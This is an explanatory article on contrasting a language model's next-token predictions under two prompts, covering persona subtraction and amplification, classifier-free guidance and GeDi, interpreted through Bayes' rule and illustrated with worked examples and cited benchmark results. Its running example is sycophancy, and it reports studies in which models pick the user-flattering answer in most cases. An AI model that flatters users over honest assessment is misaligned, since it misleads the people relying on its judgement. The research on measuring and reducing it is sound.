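# Contrasting a language model's predictions under two prompts: the Bayesian classifier reading and its limits

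## What does it mean to contrast a model's predictions under two prompts?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text from everything before it, including any instructions. Contrasting two prompts means running the same model over the same passage under two different instructions and comparing the predictions. Researchers use the comparison to measure how strongly an instruction such as "write as a pirate" affects a passage. They also use it to change the passage, by shifting the predictions further towards the pirate style or away from it. People often describe shifting away as making the model write as "not a pirate", but it is not obvious that the arithmetic justifies this description.

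### Tokens, logits and probabilities

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and only the differences between them matter, for a reason that comes out of the next step. A function named softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With z(x) for the logit of token x:

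p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y)), with the sum running over every token y

The result is the next-token distribution, a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. A program then picks a token, at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or by taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

Most of the work below happens in log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities. A certain event has log-probability 0, an even chance has about −0.69, and rarer events sit further below zero. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, which is why people speak of "subtracting" a persona when the underlying operation divides one probability by another. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula also shows how log-probabilities relate to logits:

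log p(x) = z(x) − log Σ exp(z(y))

The last term does not depend on x, so a log-probability is a logit shifted by the same amount for every token.

### Prompts and personas

A prompt is text placed before the model's own writing to direct it. In a chatbot, it usually consists of the user's message and a system prompt, in which the operator sets general rules of behaviour. A persona prompt is an instruction to write as a given character or with a given trait, and p1 is the model's next-token distribution under that prompt. The comparison is with p0, the distribution under a reference prompt, which may be empty, a stock line for an assistant, or a description of the opposite character.

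*Steering at the Source* (2026), a study of persona control inside the network, gives a typical pair. Its system prompts for sycophancy, the field's word for flattery, begin "You are a Sycophancy assistant." and the neutral ones begin "You are a helpful assistant." (For a second trait, evil, the neutral prompts go on to ask for kindness and ethical answers, so "neutral" there is already close to an opposite persona.)

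Personas vary greatly in how far they move the distribution. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) varied only the identity named in a question prompt, using 16 identities, and recorded the probability of the correct answer token. The negatively described student identity lowered that probability by 0.0027 on average relative to the base identity, a tiny but statistically clear effect. By contrast, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *ROSE Doesn't Do That* that replacing some words of a safety-focused system prompt made a model's answers much less safe.

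Flattery is a good running example because models do it without any persona prompt. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) put 300 philosophical questions to two models, each time stating the user's opinion and offering two answers, one of which matched it. Gemma 2 27B chose the matching answer in 59.7% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in 84%, where random guessing would give 50%. The study also scores each item by the log-probability of the flattering answer minus that of the honest one, which compares two tokens under one prompt. Contrasting prompts instead means taking the difference between the same token's log-probabilities under two prompts.

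Suppose a user has described a plan, the reply so far reads "Your plan is", and only four tokens can follow. Under the reference prompt, "great" has probability 0.30, "sound" 0.30, "risky" 0.25 and "flawed" 0.15. Under a prompt that asks for a flatterer, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The persona ratio, p1 divided by p0, is 2 for "great", 0.83 for "sound", 0.4 for "risky" and 0.33 for "flawed". A ratio above 1 means that the flatterer prompt makes the word more likely, so by Bayes' rule the word counts as evidence of a flatterer.

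### The subtraction rule

The obvious way to get less flattery is to ask for less. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, object that naming a thing in a prompt can make it more likely: "do not mention cats" may bring on cats. They also point out that ordinary language has no good way to state how much of a trait one wants. Subtraction gets around both problems. It asks for the unwanted trait in a separate run, where the request can do no harm, and then divides out whatever that run favoured:

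q(x) ∝ p0(x) × (p1(x) / p0(x))^(−w)

Here q is the new distribution, w is a weight that sets the strength, and ∝ means "proportional to": after computing the right-hand side for every token, one divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. In logarithms the rule takes the log-probability under the reference prompt and subtracts w times the log-ratio:

log q(x) = log p0(x) − w × (log p1(x) − log p0(x)) + constant

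With w = 1, we do the calculation for the flatterer by dividing each reference probability by its persona ratio, then dividing the results by their total, 1.585.

| Next token | Reference p0 | Flatterer p1 | Persona ratio | p0 divided by ratio | Subtraction with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| sound | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.360 | 0.227 |
| risky | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.394 |
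| flawed | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.450 | 0.284 |

The probability of "sound" falls, even though the flatterer uses the word less than the reference does. Dividing by the ratio raises it from 0.30 to 0.36, but "risky" and "flawed" rise by much more, so "sound" ends below 0.30 once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A word gains only if its ratio is low enough compared with those of the other words, which at this weight means below 1/1.585, or about 0.63.

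To write a whole reply, a program repeats the contrast at every token. It runs the model once with each prompt, combines the two sets of logits, picks a token, and appends that token to both copies of the text, as shown in the pseudocode Zhong and colleagues give for their variant. Both runs therefore always continue the same reply, including words that neither prompt alone would have been likely to produce. Each token takes two runs of the model instead of one.

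The pseudocode works in logits, while the rule above uses probabilities. After normalisation the two agree exactly. Substituting the formula for log-probabilities into the rule gives

log q(x) = (1 + w) × z0(x) − w × z1(x) + constant

where z0 and z1 are the logits under the two prompts and the constant has absorbed both softmax totals. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. To check this on the example, take logits that exceed the log-probabilities by 5 in the reference run and by 3 in the flatterer run. With w = 1 every token's combined score goes up by 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, and the four final probabilities do not move.

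The equivalence is useful in practice because commercial services tend to return log-probabilities but not raw logits. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on it for that reason, and also notes that the OpenAI interfaces it used return only the 20 most likely tokens. This limit matters little when the answer is a digit from 0 to 5. It matters more for subtraction, because a token in one prompt's top 20 may be missing from the other's, which makes its ratio impossible to compute.

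### Three published forms

Subtracting a persona from an ordinary prompt is the form that the flatterer example uses. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, contrasted a raw prompt with the same prompt behind a prefix describing some attribute, and used the difference in either direction to reduce toxic output and gender bias and to control sentiment. Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, use the rule with a fixed weight as a baseline. In their text experiments a neutral prompt asks for sentences about a broad category, such as beverages, and a second prompt asks for one kind, such as wine. (Their language model fills in masked tokens and does not write from left to right, but the arithmetic on the logits is the same.)

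*Less is More* (2025) gives a small demonstration of how this changes a text. The user's prompt asks for a very short description of a dragon, and the prompt to subtract is "Describe its flying ability." Ordinary decoding describes a creature with wings, "capable of flight." With the subtraction, the description still mentions wings but omits that phrase. This is a single example, presumably hand-picked.

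Other work uses the contrast in the opposite direction, to amplify a persona. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the model's logits under a target system prompt, such as one for a six-year-old child, and adds a multiple of the difference between them and the logits under a default assistant prompt. In the flatterer example, amplifying with weight 1 raises the probability of "great" from 0.60 to about 0.82, and "flawed" ends up at about 0.01.

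Algebraically, this is the subtraction rule with p0 and p1 exchanged. Subtracting the flatterer from the reference is the same calculation as amplifying the reference against the flatterer, and authors choose the name based on which prompt interests them. *PromptCD* (2026) makes the symmetry explicit. It uses two prompts for each behaviour, one to encourage it and one to discourage it, and runs both at every step.

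Another variant uses a third distribution. In *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) aim to improve answers to mathematics, coding and science questions. They run the model on the question alone, then with a line introducing an example of excellent reasoning, then with a line introducing wrong reasoning. They take the distribution from the first run as the base and reweight it using the ratio between the other two. They define their target over whole answers; the table gives the single-token version.

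In the table, b is that separate base distribution. In the last row, p1 comes from the positive prompt and p0 from the negative one.

| Form | Example | New distribution, before normalising | Starts from | Weight zero gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a persona from an ordinary prompt | Koulischer and colleagues, fixed-weight baseline | p0 × (p1 / p0)^(−w) | the reference, p0 | ordinary writing under the reference prompt |
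| Amplify a target prompt against a default one | Dong and colleagues | p1 × (p1 / p0)^w | the persona, p1 | ordinary writing under the persona prompt |
| Tilt a base by the ratio of a positive to a negative prompt | Tan and colleagues | b × (p1 / p0)^w | the base, b | the base, unchanged |

"No steering" therefore means something different in each row, so interpreting a weight of zero in a results table requires knowing which distribution it leaves. In the amplifying form, the persona prompt still has its full effect at a weight of zero.

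The weights are also hard to compare. In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) borrow both the method and its name from image generation. They start from the prediction under the prompt they want to move away from and add γ times the difference between the two predictions. If that prompt is the flatterer, γ = 0 gives the pure flatterer, γ = 1 gives the reference, and only values above 1 subtract the flatterer, so w = γ − 1. Tan and colleagues divide by their parameter α, so a larger α weakens the contrast.

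Zhong and colleagues compute z0 − α × z1, without the factor 1 + w on z0. For α below 1, this ranks tokens exactly as the subtraction rule does with w = α / (1 − α), so their α of 0.5 corresponds to w = 1. But the probabilities are flatter. In the flatterer example, "risky" is still the most likely token, but its probability is 0.32 instead of the 0.39 the full rule gives. This flattening affects random sampling but not greedy decoding, which their pseudocode uses and which always takes the top token. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), which contrasts a strong model with a weak one, keeps the extra factor to separate the strength of the contrast from the overall scale of the logits, so that changing one does not change the other.

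Dekoninck and colleagues get the same separation by dividing a weighted sum of log-probabilities by the sum of its weights. In their main example, a model writes a one-sentence fairy tale. They take its log-probabilities when prompted to write for or as a child and subtract 0.6 times its log-probabilities under an adult prompt. The weights sum to 0.4, and dividing by 0.4 gives weights of 2.5 and −1.5, so their 0.6 corresponds to w = 1.5 in the notation here. The child prompt alone produced a tale about a brave princess who outwits a grumpy dragon. With the adult prompt subtracted, the tale had a unicorn that "pooped ice cream" and a land made of candy.

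### What the subtraction leaves behind

The fairy tale is certainly less adult, but it may also be more childish than most children. The flatterer example gives reason to suspect a similar overcorrection. Subtraction raises the combined probability of the two critical words, "risky" and "flawed", from 0.40 under the reference prompt to 0.68, and reduces the probability of "great" to less than a third of its former value. These changes don't reflect any reassessment of the plan. "Risky" rises because a flatterer avoids the word, and "great" falls because a flatterer likes it, even though an honest adviser would also use it for a good plan.

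Koulischer and colleagues compare a fixed-weight baseline, which divides by a ratio, with an operation they call NOT, which subtracts the unwanted class's share of probability from the total. The two gave measurably different results on images and antibody sequences. Either operation could arguably be called "not". Dividing the flatterer out once leaves the distribution 0.095, 0.227, 0.394, 0.284, but it is unclear whether someone who is not a flatterer would write that way.

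## In what sense is the probability ratio a classifier for the persona?

Subtraction divides each token's probability by its persona ratio, so the meaning of the result depends on what the ratio measures. The ratio is usually interpreted through Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. Here the hypothesis is that a flatterer is writing the reply, and each new token is evidence for or against it.

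### From a ratio to a probability

Suppose that a fifth of a large pool of writers are flatterers, and that one writer from the pool is producing the reply while a reader sees it one token at a time. When the next token x appears, Bayes' rule gives

P(flatterer | text, x) = P(flatterer | text) × P(x | text, flatterer) / P(x | text)

where the vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is the token's probability if a flatterer is writing, and p1 stands in for it. The bottom is the token's probability for a reader who does not know who is writing, and p0 stands in for that. The fraction is then the persona ratio. The persona posterior is the probability, given the text so far, that the persona is writing (before any text it is the prior), so the rule shortens to

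new posterior = old posterior × persona ratio

If the persona has a prior probability of 0.2, the word "great", with a ratio of 2, gives a posterior of 0.4, and "flawed", with a ratio of one third, gives 0.067. Researchers call this an implicit classifier because it yields a probability for the persona without anyone having trained a classifier.

The posterior equals the prior on average. Weighting the four possible posteriors by each word's probability under the reference gives 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.167 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.067 = 0.2, which is the prior. The two should match because a reader who expected the next word to raise the posterior should have raised it already.

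Over a longer text the ratios multiply. If an exclamation mark with a ratio of 1.5 follows "great", the posterior becomes 0.2 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.6. In logarithms the same update is a sum:

log posterior = log prior + sum of the log-ratios

The sum of the tokens' log-ratios equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the whole text under the two prompts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Weak evidence can therefore build up. A hundred bland words with a log-ratio of −0.03 each would together divide the posterior by about 20, though each alone would lower it by only about 3%.

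### A rival persona as the reference

The derivation needs a p0 that covers every writer in the pool, flatterers included. Many reference prompts are narrower. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), for example, runs a model under two prompts that describe opposite extremes of a personality trait, such as honesty-humility, and then averages or contrasts the two distributions. Neither extreme contains the other. For a pair like this, Bayes' rule works on odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other:

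new odds = old odds × persona ratio

The ratio is now a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the token is under one hypothesis than under the other. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. The token "great" doubles the odds to 0.5, which raises the probability to 0.33.

| Next token | Persona ratio | Posterior if the reference covers all writers | Posterior if the reference is one rival persona |
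|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2.00 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| sound | 0.83 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| risky | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| flawed | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0.077 |

The numbers are close here because the ratios are moderate. A ratio of 100 against a rival would raise the odds to 25 and the probability to 0.96. The same ratio against a mixture of all writers would give a probability of 20, which is impossible.

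The meaning of "not a flatterer" also depends on the reference. It means the rest of the pool when the reference covers everyone, but only the critic when the reference is a stern critic. In the second case, the classifier has to assign even a bored clerk's text to either the flatterer or the critic.

A default assistant prompt falls somewhere in between. "You are a helpful assistant" describes a different character from the flatterer, but models also flatter without any persona prompt, so the flatterer presumably still has some weight under the default prompt.

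### One distribution behind both prompts

Both readings assume that a single joint distribution over writers and texts lies behind the two runs, and that adding a prompt amounts to conditioning on who is writing. Part of this comes for free. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that one can write any unprompted model as a mixture, for instance by treating the source of each training text as a hidden variable. Sorting the sources into two groups gives

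P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

where P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ the well-behaved part and α the weight of the bad one. A prompt then changes the weights. *PICLe* (2024), a method for bringing out a chosen persona by means of examples, uses the same form with a whole continuum of personas in place of two groups.

Such a decomposition exists for every model, so its existence is not evidence about what prompts do. The classifier reading also assumes that the words "You are a Sycophancy assistant." select the flattering component and leave it otherwise unchanged. But the network computes the probability of a continuation given those words, and a document that opens with them might continue as a parody of flattery or as a refusal.

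The claim is safest when each training sequence is generated from a hidden task drawn from a prior. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on artificial sequences generated this way from a known prior. The predictor that minimises the ordinary training loss on such data is exactly a Bayesian mixture, weighted by the posterior over tasks. A network would reach this predictor with infinite data, infinite capacity and perfect optimisation, and real networks approximate it.

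*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges that a pretrained model has no known prior over personas, and so no true posterior to compare with. The paper instead expresses the network's internal state, after many statements in one persona's voice, as a weighted sum of three persona vectors. The weight on the correct persona ends at 0.96 on average. This is not a posterior probability, because the fit also allows negative weights.

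In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend the conditioning view for chatbots. They describe prompting a pretrained model as conditioning "in the sense of probability distributions", and they argue that this view still holds after later training, which refines one character, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete an account it gives.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) ran a behavioural test in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples in which a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, answered whether it would say a given statement. They recorded the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to a new question. This probability followed an S-shaped curve as examples were added, as expected if it tracks the odds of the persona against everything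 else and examples add to the logarithm of those odds. The predictions of a formula with four fitted parameters, which also covers runs with altered activations, correlated at 0.98 with the held-out results.

However, the evidence grew more slowly than simple addition would predict. Independent examples of equal strength should raise the log-odds in proportion to their number N, but Bigelow and colleagues needed N to the power 1 − α, where α is a discount. With a discount of one half, 100 examples would count as much as 10 independent ones. This is compatible with Bayesian updating, since the hundredth example of a psychopath may well repeat what the first ten revealed. But the discount comes from fitting the data, and the test assumes that the probability of the persona's answer is the posterior, which a sceptic would question.

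### A ceiling on the ratio

The mixture reading has a consequence that anyone can check with the two runs alone. Write π for the current persona posterior and r for the next-token distribution of all the other writers together. If the reference really covers everyone, then

p0(x) = π × p1(x) + (1 − π) × r(x)

Since r(x) cannot be negative, p0(x) is at least π × p1(x). Dividing both sides by π × p0(x) gives

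p1(x) / p0(x) ≤ 1 / π

A token's ratio cannot exceed one divided by the current posterior, because the update would then produce a probability above 1. With a posterior of 0.2, the maximum ratio is 5, and all four words in the example stay below it. Once "great" and the exclamation mark have raised the posterior to 0.6, the maximum falls to 1.67. For the same reason, a ratio of 2 for "great" rules out any prior above one half.

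The same argument holds for whole texts, so the log-ratios can never add up to more than minus the logarithm of the prior. For a prior of 0.2, that limit is 1.61, however long the text. A flatterer's text must therefore eventually become nearly as predictable under the reference prompt as under the flatterer prompt. If the log-ratio instead averaged 0.1 over 500 tokens, the total would be 50, and the prior would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻²². If the gap never closed, the prior would have to be zero. The sum has no lower limit, so evidence against the flatterer can accumulate indefinitely.

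*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars at night as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The study then scored each answer twice, under its own role prompt and under "You are a helpful assistant". The score was the running average of surprise, which is minus the log-probability, so the gap between the two scores at any point is the average log-ratio up to that point. This gap shrank as the text went on.

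The paper speculates that this reflects the posterior moving from the Assistant towards the role. The mixture reading requires the gap to close, but a closing gap is weak evidence for it, because any predictor that picks up style from the preceding words will give pirate talk a higher probability after a paragraph of it. To stay under the ceiling, the average gap must also eventually shrink at least as fast as one divided by the number of tokens, and a downward slope alone does not show that it does.

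### Opposing control codes

People used Bayes' rule to steer text before they wrote persona prompts for chatbots. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a small language model trained on labelled text, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. It ran this model under the desired label, or control code, and under the opposite one, then applied Bayes' rule to compute, for every candidate next token, the probability that the text belonged to the desired class. It raised this probability to a power above 1 and multiplied a larger model's token probabilities by the result.

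The method's appeal was its speed. An ordinary classifier has to evaluate every candidate continuation separately, and a vocabulary has 20,000 entries or more. Two runs of the small model score all of them at once, which Krause and colleagues estimate takes roughly a ten-thousandth of the computation. In practice, their method took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the larger model alone and 3.116 for PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal states.

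The contrast also removes whatever the two labels have in common. A model that has learned from film reviews gives a word like "cinematic" too much probability under either label, say 0.05 where ordinary prose would give it 0.0001. Generating text directly from the positive label keeps the 0.05, and the text drifts towards a film review. The ratio between the labels is 1, so the contrast neither favours nor disfavours the word.

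Krause and colleagues tested this on the openings of book chapters. Human raters found that text written directly by the review model did not read like a book. When the same model only guided GPT2-XL, a general language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the text read like a book and took on the intended tone. A persona contrast should benefit in the same way, because politeness and formatting habits common to the flatterer and assistant runs cancel if the reference also has them.

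GeDi is a clear case of the rival reading, since its two codes cover all the options. Its designers did not fully trust the classifier they got from Bayes' rule. They cite earlier findings that, on large datasets, classifiers built from generative models generally do worse than classifiers trained directly. So they added a training term that rewards correct classification, which improved accuracy but made the model worse at predicting text. They also divide log-probabilities by text length, which departs from Bayes' rule and affects calibration. Contrasting a chatbot's predictions under two prompts involves no added training for classification.

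### Guidance without a classifier

The phrase "implicit classifier" comes from image generation. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Dhariwal and Nichol had steered such models in 2021 with a separate classifier, which had to learn to recognise noisy, half-finished images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, replaced it with two predictions from the image model itself, one with the class label and one without. They took their inspiration from

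implicit classifier p(c | z) ∝ p(z | c) / p(z)

where z is the noisy image and c the class. Their rule combines the two predictions in the same way as amplifying a persona prompt against a default.

Their setting suits the mixture reading far better than prompts do. During training they removed the label from a random share of the images, so the network learned the unlabelled prediction from the same images. In the ideal case that prediction is the average over the classes, weighted by their frequency. Chatbot training has no comparable step to make the model's writing under "You are a helpful assistant" an average of its writing under all persona prompts.

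Even so, Ho and Salimans caution that it is "not obvious a priori" that inverting a generative model with Bayes' rule yields a good classifier. They cite Grandvalet and Bengio, who found in 2004 that directly trained classifiers generally beat those derived from generative models, even in artificial cases where the generative model had exactly the right form. Grünwald and Langford showed in 2007 that when the form is wrong, as Ho and Salimans expected of their own model, a classifier from Bayes' rule may fail to reach the best available answer even with unlimited data.

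Another of their caveats applies only to images. The network predicts directions in which to change an image, and the difference between two such predictions need not match any classifier. Text written from left to right avoids this problem because every text has a definite probability under each prompt, and therefore a definite ratio. However, multiplying that ratio by the prior may not give a probability.

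In the experiments on small images, a weight of 0.1 improved FID (a distance from real images, where lower is better) from 1.80 to 1.55. A weight of 4 worsened FID to 26.2 but raised the Inception score (which rewards images that a classifier recognises with confidence) from 54 to 260. The implicit classifier evidently pushed in a useful direction, but these scores do not measure how often it would have named the right class.

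Steering and classifying also differ in whether they need the prior. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) writes out the implicit classifier in full:

log p(c | z) = log p(z | c) + log p(c) − log p(z)

Guidance uses only the way this quantity changes with the image, and log p(c), the prior, does not change, so it disappears. In text, the current posterior multiplies the ratio of every candidate token by the same number, and normalisation removes it. Subtraction with a weight of 1 therefore divides each token's probability by the probability that the persona is writing, whatever the prior. A wrong prior spoils the classification and leaves the steering untouched. (Dividing by the probability of the persona is still a different calculation from multiplying by the probability of its absence.)

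### From images to text

Sanchez and colleagues applied the derivation to language models by letting c be the prompt and replacing the image with the text. This required no special training, because a language model can continue a text with or without a prompt. The class is then "this prompt came before the text", which is narrower than "a flatterer is writing". Taken literally, this class also has a tiny prior, because one exact string of words almost never precedes a given text. That makes the ceiling on the ratio so high that practically nothing could exceed it.

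The paper's main results concern steering towards a prompt. With a guidance strength of 1.5 (an amplifying weight of 0.5), LLaMA-7B's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. PaLM-540B, a far larger model, had scored 77.9%. Gains were common on the other benchmarks, but all four LLaMA models did worse on the question sets BoolQ and TriviaQA. The smallest model tested on programming tasks solved 11.0% of them at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at 2.0.

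The experiment closest to persona prompting contrasted an edited system prompt, such as one asking for a sad response, with the chatbot's default prompt. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged that the answer guided at a strength of 3 followed the system prompt better in 75% of cases. The guided answers were no less relevant to the user's question.

Sanchez and colleagues also compared guidance, which runs the model twice, with a single run of a model twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, and each method did better on two of the other four. They conclude that guidance generally performs as well as a model twice the size, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two methods are equal.

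One experiment examined the ratio directly. Using the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", it ranked the vocabulary at each step by the log-ratio of each token's probability with the prompt to its probability without it. Words about dragons and large buildings ranked near the top, and "Queensland" and "1913" near the bottom, as expected if the ratio acts as a classifier for the prompt. The bottom of the list also included code fragments such as "guiName" and "soDeliveryDate". These are very unlikely with or without the prompt, so their ratios compare two tiny probabilities and are little evidence of how well the tokens fit the prompt.

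### What later work has kept

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that refine many tokens in parallel, still uses almost the same short derivation of guidance from Bayes' rule. It also keeps the training step of randomly removing the conditioning signal, which ordinary prompt contrasts lack.

Work on prompts tends to treat the probabilities more loosely. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) puts "classifier" in quotation marks and adds a plausibility cutoff, which bars tokens that the model gives very low probability under the normal prompt, even if their ratio is high. The paper acknowledges that the cutoff departs from the probabilistic interpretation but keeps the cutoff because it performs well. The code fragments in the dragon example suggest why a rule like this helps.

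A rival interpretation treats the log-ratio as an implicit reward instead of a classifier. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) contrasts a model with a copy fine-tuned for one user, and uses the log-ratio to score how well a text suits that user. This follows from the theory of training on human preferences, where the best compromise between high reward and closeness to a reference model has probabilities proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward / β). Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a constant.

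The subtraction rule fits this pattern exactly for a single token. It samples in proportion to p0 × exp(−w × log-ratio), which is the best compromise when each unit of log-ratio towards the flatterer lowers the reward by w points. This account doesn't require a pool of writers or a prior. It also allows ratios above the ceiling, because a reward can take any value. However, it doesn't give the probability that a flatterer is writing.

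## How does the wording of the two prompts change what is subtracted?

The persona ratio compares two hypotheses, each defined by the exact wording of one prompt. Any difference between the prompts can change the ratio, including differences in topic, length, format and tone.

Suppose that the flatterer prompt also asks for short replies and the reference prompt doesn't. The ratio then splits exactly into two factors:

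p(x | flattering, short) / p(x | neither) = [p(x | flattering, short) / p(x | short)] × [p(x | short) / p(x | neither)]

The left bracket is the effect of flattery among short replies, and the right bracket is the effect of asking for brevity. Subtraction divides out both effects. Suppose the marker that ends a reply has probability 0.05 under the reference and 0.20 under the flatterer prompt. Its ratio is 4, so subtraction with a weight of 1 cuts the 0.05 to 0.0125 before normalising. Replies will tend to run longer, although length has nothing to do with flattery. A classifier using the same ratio would count the early end of a critic's short reply as evidence of a flatterer.

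Asking for short replies in both prompts fixes this, leaving only the left bracket. The film-review style cancelled in the same way between GeDi's opposing labels, but here someone has to notice the difference between the prompts and match them.

### What the reference keeps

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* compares two reference prompts for a contrast meant to make a model follow rules. The first omits only the rules from the system prompt, such as "Do not repeat the answer", so the contrast isolates their effect. The second omits the whole system prompt and keeps only the user's message, so the contrast also amplifies whatever else the system prompt contained.

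The same formula can give different methods depending on the reference prompt. *Accept or Repair* (2026) studies questions that a model should answer from a supplied passage, and four of the published methods it compares use the amplifying rule from the first section. Two of them contrast with a prompt that has no passage, one with a prompt that has a passage from a different example, and one with a prompt that instructs the model to do the opposite. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt without a passage also omits the words "according to the passage", so the ratio mixes the effects of the passage and the instruction. Using a passage from a different example changes the content but keeps the general form of the prompt.

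Leaving the reference prompt empty may not make it neutral. *Accept or Repair* adds no system message, but the Llama 3.1 chat template inserts its default system header anyway. Even without a header, a chatbot has a default character from its training.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time and used its choices to compute a preference score for each task. They repeated this on 200 tasks with "You are a helpful assistant." in front, and the scores correlated at 0.975 with those from the run without it. An evil persona's scores correlated at −0.15 with the default ones. So the empty prompt and the stock assistant prompt probably define much the same hypothesis for this model. But choices between tasks are a coarse measure, and the two prompts could still produce different next-token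 probabilities.

### Contrast with the default assistant

Dong and colleagues ran the broadest test of a stock assistant prompt as the reference. In logits, with z1 for the target prompt and z0 for the default, their amplifying rule is

new logits = z1 + w × (z1 − z0)

They applied it to three sizes of Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B, always with greedy or near-greedy decoding, on five benchmarks:

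- IFEval checks constraints that a program can verify, such as "no commas". Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to move the constraints into the system prompt. Without contrast, this changed strict accuracy by at most 0.3 points.
- OffTopicEval confines the model to one of 21 domains, such as medicine. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of in-domain questions it accepts and the average share of out-of-domain questions it refuses.
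- Prompt-Steering measures how far persona statements move the model's answers to questions about personality, politics, ethics and risk. The results below are for a single statement.
- The inverse-capability test asks the model to solve school maths problems as a strong or a weak student.
- Readability control asks for text by writers aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, and measures the distance in school grades from the right reading level.

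Each cell gives the results at weights 0, 1 and 2. Lower is better in the weak-student and readability columns.

| Model | IFEval strict accuracy, % | OffTopicEval combined score | Prompt-Steering | Weak student, % correct | Strong student, % correct | Readability gap, grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 / 65.0 / 60.3 | 51.8 / 45.4 / 37.5 | 0.60 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 88.0 / 46.5 / 30.0 | 91.0 / 89.5 / 83.0 | 2.80 / 2.23 / 2.10 |
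| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 / 68.0 / 61.0 | 54.1 / 63.8 / 68.6 | 0.69 / 0.76 / 0.80 | 91.0 / 31.5 / 11.0 | 92.5 / 90.0 / 75.5 | 3.36 / 2.09 / 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 / 70.4 / 65.6 | 50.2 / 60.8 / 66.4 | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.83 | 94.5 / 44.5 / 21.5 | 95.0 / 96.5 / 83.0 | 2.74 / 2.39 / 2.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 80.3 / 76.7 | 17.6 / 49.9 / 49.0 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.87 | 43.0 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 83.5 / 75.5 / 65.5 | 1.66 / 1.46 / 1.39 |
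| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 45.7 / 56.2 / 57.1 | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.91 | 19.0 / 13.0 / 10.5 | 89.0 / 88.0 / 81.5 | 3.13 / 2.70 / 2.55 |

The contrast had its largest effect where the persona conflicts with being a capable assistant. Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of the problems when told to be a weak student, almost as many as when told to be a strong one. Applying the contrast at weight 2 reduced the weak student's score to 11%. On IFEval, where following the constraints is also the helpful thing to do, the contrast raised scores by an average of 3.1 points at weight 1 (the paper's text gives 5.2), but at weight 2 it lowered them in four of the five models. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a weight between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only for personas that conflict with the assistant's usual behavior.

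The strong student also got worse, by 7.5 to 18 points at weight 2. The paper treats this as a general drawback of large weights, and that may be the full explanation. But the strong student differs from the default assistant in being a student as well as being strong, and the contrast amplifies both differences.

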